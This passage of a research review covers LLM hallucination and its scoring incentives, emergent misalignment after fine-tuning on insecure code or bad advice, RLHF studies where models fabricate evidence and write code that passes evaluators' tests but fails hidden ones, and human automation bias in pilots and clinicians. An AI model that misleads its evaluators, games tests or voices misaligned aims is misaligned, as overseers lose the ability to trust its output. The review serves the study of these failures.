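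Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their result applies to models that stay calibrated to their training text. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would not hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of language.

### Facts that appear only once

A method from Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing from a training collection. The share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of new mentions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that in that case a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. It should rarely get a country's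 capital wrong, because each capital appears in the text many times.

In the exact version of this result, the guaranteed minimum error rate is lower for smaller training sets. The minimum is reduced by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and by a further small amount that depends on how many wrong answers are possible. For a calibrated model and a once-only share of 20%, the minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with one million. The theorem also assumes that each fact has a single wording and that no fact helps to predict another. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

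Hallucinations can have causes other than missing facts. Made-up references have been a prominent problem, even though the title of a published article usually appears in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The form in which a model receives text can also cause errors. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Such models receive the word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

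### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model to admit ignorance if the example answers do so, but it can also have the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on facts new to the model first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. One likely reason for the rise is that such examples train the model to give definite answers to questions it could not have answered from its earlier training.

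Wrong example answers can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some gave malicious advice, for example, or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

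The same flawed code had almost no such effect when the requests explained that it was for a computer-security class. The change therefore depended both on the wrong answers and on whether the person asking would have wanted them.

Wrong advice in ordinary language has a similar effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found the same effect after training models on incorrect answers in several other fields, and reported that training on a few hundred good examples reversed it. The 2026 *Nature* version of Betley and colleagues' original study reports misalignment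 rates of up to 50%.

The researchers deliberately made the answers in these datasets bad, usually all of them, so the datasets were much worse than a careless annotator would produce. The experiments show that a model can generalise from wrong labels far beyond the subject of those labels, but they give little reason to expect the same when a few per cent of the answers are honest mistakes.

### Training on human approval

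In RLHF, developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. But when raters can't easily check an answer, a wrong one that looks right gets the same reward as a correct one.

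In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks for which they already had reliable answers. In the first, a model with about seven billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of similar size wrote short programs to solve set problems.

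The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

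Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table gives percentages before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Answers misjudged | Wrong answers accepted |
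|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The evaluators approved more answers in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first reading case, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers after RLHF, which is worse than chance.

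The evaluators made more errors after RLHF even though they spent at least as much time on the task. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds instead of 540). Depending on the case, 71% to 90% of the evaluators made more errors.

The evaluators' written reasons help explain the change. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the earlier model's quotations were often irrelevant or contradicted its own choice. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the false evidence fitted them better. One evaluator cited an answer's invented statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only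 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator easily spotted its mistake.

Wen and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted grew much less than when approval was rewarded. On the reading task, this reward did not improve the arguments, and evaluators often chose "not sure". On the programming task, evaluators' confidence matched the programs' correctness better. This suggests that the misleading answers came from rewarding approval rather than from the training method itself.

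### The objection to the approval experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward model for the reading task was not given the passage. It received only the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, so it could not check an answer against the passage and could only score how good the argument sounded.

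The language model also received very little of the passage, because the code cut each one to fit a limit of about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original settings, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

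They then reran the training with general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But unlike in the original experiment, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or other settings.

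According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that it had limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators often have limited information too. This is a fair point about real evaluators, but the original paper does not mention that the passages were cut. A developer would also normally give a reward model the material it was supposed to evaluate.

The objection does not affect the whole study. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so we have no reason to doubt that people found those particular wrong answers more convincing. They reran only one of the two reading set-ups. They did not repeat the training for programming, where they found a less severe error that cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

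The size of the effect under ordinary conditions is therefore unknown. The reading experiment illustrates an extreme case. The reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its labels carried almost no information about the truth, and training could improve little besides persuasiveness. When the reward model had access to the passage, the same kind of reward led to more correct answers.

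### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After training, developers compare versions of a model on standard tests, and most of these tests count only right answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests in their 2025 paper. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Under this scoring, a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, which is better than the certain zero for saying "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that gives no answer when it would have to guess. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often gave no answer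 and made far fewer mistakes.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

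This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point (t = 0.5) | 3 points (t = 0.75) | 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
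| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that is 60% sure should say "I don't know", and one that is 90% sure should answer. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

Exams such as the American SAT once penalised wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. A single model can adjust to different confidence thresholds if it is told the penalty, but without that information, a model that suits one threshold will do badly at another.

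In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first; otherwise it declined to answer. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a 1-point penalty, so they may be off by about one percentage point.

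| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed a third or more of the wrong answers from every model and about two-thirds from three of them. It also lowered accuracy every time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a deduction of 1 point per wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, in GPT-5's case from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring rule, versions with the safeguard did better at every penalty, including zero. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined.)

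This experiment examines which version of a model a developer would pick, not whether changing the scores would lead developers to train better models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the argument, notes that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. The incentive to score well is also not overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA.

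Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses. Users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well when the penalty is stated may not do so in ordinary use. The scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and a useful reply such as "probably 1912, but check" doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

### How well confidence tracks accuracy in current models

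Pretrained models can be well calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI found that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, because pretraining rewards calibration and the later stages reward other things. Most chatbot users, however, see only the wording of an answer and not its probability.

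The wording of an answer can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek named a type of group purchase. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots responded with "I don't know."

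Of the four models in the table above, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer about 1% of SimpleQA questions, Grok 4 about 4%, GPT-5 about 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%. About 72% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave were right, compared with between 51% and 55% for the other three. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right. When it was instructed always to guess, its accuracy across all questions rose from 37% to 46%, which implies that it was right on only about 27% of the questions it had previously left unanswered.

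Kalai and colleagues then checked whether the models could adjust their answers to a stated confidence level. The models declined more often as the reward for declining rose. At the 50% threshold, all four scored above zero, so more than half of their answers were right. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. At the 75% threshold, this means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. The researchers call this strong overconfidence.

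The result comes from one set of short factual questions, and each model ran on its default settings. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test measures confidence by whether a model answers, so it does not show how accurate a model would be if it wrote "I am 90% sure".

Models can do much better when the question contains a warning sign, such as an invented name. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 language models on 200 invented microbe names, asking how much was known about each species and allowing "NA" for unknown ones. The models treated the invented species as real in 33.6% of their responses, but individual models' rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" for 97.5% of the names and Grok 4 for 96%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, did best, at 99.5%, so a larger model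 is not always better at this.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were very good at rejecting invented microbes, yet nearly half of their responses on SimpleQA were wrong. The two tests differ in several ways, including whether they explicitly offer "NA" as an answer. But an invented name has probably never appeared in the training text, whereas SimpleQA questions are usually about real people or events that the model has learned something about. That partial knowledge may be enough to produce a specific, plausible answer but not a correct one.

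## Automation bias among professionals, from cockpits to clinics

The volunteer who accepted "Fox, 97%" had never come across a Shiba Inu and had little to check the prediction against. Pilots and doctors, by contrast, have years of training, other instruments or test results to consult, and strong reasons to get the answer right. Organisations that keep a person in charge of an automated system rely on such people to catch its mistakes, but AHRQ, a US government health agency, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

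### Early accounts of the problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But hardly anyone can concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The operator also gets out of practice at the task, and then has to take over in the unusual situation that the machine could not handle.

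Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in a 1996 book chapter. They described it as using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. A year later, in *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of a useful system "disuse", as when a crew switches off an alarm that has given too many false warnings. They also described "abuse", in which designers or managers automate a job without considering how this will affect the people doing it.

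### The flight-task experiment

To show that an aid makes people miss things, researchers need to compare its users with people who do the same job without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made this comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task with 80 students. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges. When the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the matching button. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and map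 were always accurate.

The aid worked properly on 88 events. It gave no prompt on six others, and it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses per student, counting any response to the six events without a prompt as correct.

| Events | Number | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked properly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
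| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | no figure |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

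The published paper's abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid missed, but over the whole task the students with the aid did better. They gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events, lost about two on the events without a prompt and lost about four to wrong instructions, which leaves a net gain of five. (The totals imply that students without the aid got the last six events right, since nothing was misleading them.)

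Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. It increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it worked and reduced them by about 0.51 when it failed. The aid failed on 12% of events, and at those rates it would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about 20%. This calculation assumes that students would have kept following a less reliable aid just as often, which they probably would not.

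The students followed wrong instructions from the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It announced 94% of the events, but they estimated 81%. About 94% of its instructions were correct, but they estimated 82%.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots as well as students. In their 1998 study, *Automation Bias*, pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials, flew simulated scenarios that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message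 alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

### Why a reliable aid gets less checking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain omission and commission errors mainly by attention. People with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, and checking a reliable aid nearly always confirms its output, so they gradually shift their attention to tasks where checking makes more difference. An omission error happens when nobody is watching the gauge. A commission error can happen for the same reason, or because someone looks at the gauge without really taking in the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

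Some of this shift in attention is reasonable. Suppose that checking an instruction costs c in time and effort, that acting on a wrong instruction costs L, and that a fraction f of the instructions are wrong. If a check always reveals the mistake, checking is worthwhile only when

f × L > c

In the flight task, six of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, so f, the share of wrong instructions, was about 0.064. Checking was worthwhile if a mistake was more than about 16 times as bad as the effort of a check. With an aid that gives one wrong instruction in 1,000, a mistake would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad. Responding to a false engine fire could easily be that bad, since a check takes seconds.

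A better aid can therefore make its users look worse. If an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its user checks 80% of its answers, the user catches 80 mistakes and misses 20. If the aid improves until it is wrong in only ten cases and the user now checks 10% of its answers, the user misses nine. The share of mistakes caught has dropped from 80% to 10%, but the number missed has fallen by more than half. Experiments have found this drop in the share caught. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), concluded that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

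The attention account doesn't fit every result. If the flight-task students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the students without an aid. They tracked it no better, and they reported the same difficulty and effort. Skitka found that students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. This suggests a social explanation, in which people treat the computer as a teammate and put in less effort, as they often do in groups. But the students answered the questions about responsibility after the task, and those who had relied on the aid most may have been describing what they had done.

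### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has used automated advice for decades. For example, machines that record the heart's electrical activity often print a suggested diagnosis. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted about a quarter of the machine's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners they did not need.

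An experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 produced much higher rates. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

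| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

These falls are large, but they measure the difference between getting right advice and getting wrong advice. Without any advice, the radiologists would presumably have rated some of these images wrongly too, so part of each fall comes from losing useful help. The system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, immediately after a run with no errors, and few hospitals would knowingly use such a system.

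In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Seeing predictions from a biased model, such as one that gave high odds of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding an image that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce this drop.

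Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of a model trained on systematically wrong labels. The biased model's mistakes followed a simple rule, and a clinician who worked it out could have ignored the model for older patients. Evidently, most did not, but each saw only a handful of cases and so had little chance to discover the rule.

A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's diagnostic recommendations and the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations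 for three of the six cases.

Three doctors then scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had received which version. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. Both groups received good advice on three of the six cases, so if the whole adjusted gap came from the other three, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

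Physicians could choose whether to use the chatbot, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that AI training of this length did not make them immune to automation bias. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Like the mammography experiment, it also had no group that worked without advice.

By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found little sign that doctors in a trial outside the laboratory had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from the notes of those who had not, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Comparing notes across whole groups could still miss a small number of patients whose doctors followed wrong advice, but the result suggests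 that doctors do not inevitably copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale.

### Fewer large errors, new small ones

An aid can improve an expert's work on average and still cause mistakes that the expert would not have made alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in pathology. They recruited 28 specialists, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. This percentage matters because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

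The specialists first made estimates for 20 images without AI. At least two weeks later, they made estimates for the same images with predictions from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. With the predictions, the average distance between the specialists' estimates and the reference answer fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

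The researchers also counted how often an estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the specialist's own estimate had been on the correct side, but the new one was on the wrong side, in agreement with the model. Another 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the correct one, also in agreement with the model. The specialists' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI, but when they changed sides to agree with the model, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

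The 38 cases make up 7% of the 560 estimates. Earlier medical studies found between 6% and 11% by the same measure. The 7% understates how easily a wrong prediction misleads a specialist, because the 560 estimates include those where the model was right and those where the specialist was already wrong. It may also be inflated by chance, since a pathologist who answers 24% one day might answer 27% two weeks later without any advice. A second unaided round would have shown how many answers cross the cutoff this way.

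Wrong predictions led participants to abandon a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The countdown raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points.

Rosbach and colleagues then estimated how much weight the specialists gave to the AI. In the usual model of advice-taking,

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who first said 20%, saw a prediction of 40% and settled on 30% gave the advice a weight of 0.5. In a version of this model that fitted the two weights separately, the specialists gave 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown running and 0.41 without it.

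The researchers call this pull towards the prediction an anchoring effect and treat it as a bias. But a weight near one half is what a sensible person would give to an adviser who is equally good. If two estimates have independent errors that average out to zero, the best weight for the advice is

w = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

where the variance is the average squared error. With typical errors of 15 points for the specialist and 10 for the model, the best weight is 225/(225 + 100), or 0.69, so the specialists would have used the model too little. The evidence for bias is that they did not adjust enough from one image to the next. When the prediction was poor, they gave it less weight, but it still pulled their answers towards it.

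### Does expertise protect?

In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists read the images correctly about twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of them wrong. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, or 0.18 in total between those with under five years and those with over 15. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. Experience seems to help, although neither study could separate what people had learned on the job from differences between those who stay in a profession and those who leave.

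Kahn and colleagues looked at a different kind of preparation, that of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who study military technology and learn to work with AI. They gave 236 cadets a task that members of the public in nine countries had done earlier, and compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

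On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only trials on which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers told them the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the public group.

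This is good evidence that groups differ in how they use advice, and weaker evidence that training caused the difference. Cadets choose to apply to West Point, and the academy selects among applicants. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the public group and 50% expected from guessing. A person who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores. But if lessons about AI were the cause, we might expect knowledge and experience of AI to predict who would make these errors, and they did not.

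### Algorithm aversion

Experts also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the group with access missed most of the available benefit. Some may have distrusted the model's answers, and others may not have known how to ask for them.

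Rejecting correct output from an automated system can have consequences as serious as those of over-reliance. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistakes. In other experiments, people who had not seen a system fail gave its advice more weight than the same advice from a person, a tendency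 researchers call algorithm appreciation.

This helps to explain how both failings can occur in the same profession. The mammography system began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which was likely to build trust. The order of events probably matters too. The students in the flight task and the radiologists saw the aid's answer before giving their own, while the cadets and the public answered first and then mostly kept their answers. Experiments from the 1990s also found that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so a beginner can rely too much on the same aid that a confident specialist relies on too little.

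Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They count algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. They cover trials in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, but many of these participants had apparently been right already, so they weren't rejecting the advice. The 702 people in the public group each had five easier trials, and about 45% of those trials included AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580. The analysis used 1,592 trials, so it can hardly have left out those in which the advice agreed with the first answer.

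### When following the aid is reasonable

There are two objections to concluding from the ChatGPT trial that doctors should distrust AI. Wrong information from a colleague would also mislead a doctor, so the result may have little to do with automation. And if doctors became equally sceptical of everything an AI system tells them, they would reject good advice along with bad.

Arithmetic supports the second objection. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides it in 15. Five of the overrides correct a mistake, and ten replace a right answer with a wrong one. That leaves 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 right answers. A supervisor who reviewed only the model's ten errors would see that the doctor had caught half of them and might praise the doctor's vigilance, even though the patients would have done better without the overrides.

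This doctor's doubts are far better than random. The doctor doubted five of the model's ten errors (50%) and ten of its 90 right answers (11%). If the doctor had picked 15 cases at random, only one or two would have been errors, and accuracy would have dropped to about 78% even if the doctor had corrected those errors. But right answers are so much more common than errors that even a fairly good sense of when the model is wrong produces more false alarms than catches. To break even while still catching five errors, the doctor could overturn only five right answers (5.6%).

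For a yes-or-no question, overriding the model improves accuracy only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a warning sign justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as likely to appear when the model is wrong as when it is right. The doctor in this example was 4.5 times as likely to have doubts when the model was wrong, so the model was still right in two-thirds of the cases the doctor doubted.

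But accuracy is not always the right goal. If the five corrected mistakes were missed cancers, and the ten correct answers that the doctor overrode led only to an extra scan, most patients would prefer the doctor who overrides. A doctor who doubts the model's answer can also order a test or ask a colleague before deciding, which is often better than simply accepting or rejecting the answer.

The argument for deference is also much weaker when good evidence is close at hand. The students in the flight task had gauges that were never wrong, so any override based on a gauge would have been correct. The aid's 94% record was therefore no reason to ignore the gauges, and only the effort of checking them could justify doing so. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a model learned "emphysema" from reports about air under the skin can distrust that finding and still rely on the model to detect an enlarged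 heart, but only if someone has discovered the faulty labels.

### Isolating the effect of automation

Testing the first objection, about colleagues, requires comparing wrong AI advice with both no advice and the same wrong advice from a colleague. Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of a set of cases correctly without advice, 85% with correct AI advice and 60% with wrong AI advice. A trial that compares only the last two will show a fall of 25 points, but ten of those points are the benefit of correct advice and only 15 are harm from wrong advice. If the same wrong advice from a colleague reduces accuracy to 63%, then 12 of the 15 points are the ordinary effect of being misinformed, and three are specific to the machine.

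To isolate the effect of advice coming from a machine, a study needs a group that gets no advice and a group that gets the same wrong advice from a person, in the same words and at the same point in the task. Participants should also have the same information about each adviser's past accuracy. Otherwise they may follow the machine more often because they have good reason to think it is the better adviser. The table shows which of these comparisons the main experiments made.

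| Experiment | Judgement without advice | Same advice from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Flight task, 1999 | yes, separate group | no |
| Mammograms, 2023 | no | no |
| Biased models in hospitals, 2023 | yes | no |
| ChatGPT and trained physicians, 2025 | no | no |
| Tumour cells, 2026 | yes, in an earlier round | no |
| West Point cadets, 2026 | yes, a first answer each time | yes |

The omission errors in the flight task are the clearest case in which having an aid led people to make mistakes, because students without one missed hardly any of the same events. But a human assistant who usually called out the events might have had the same effect.

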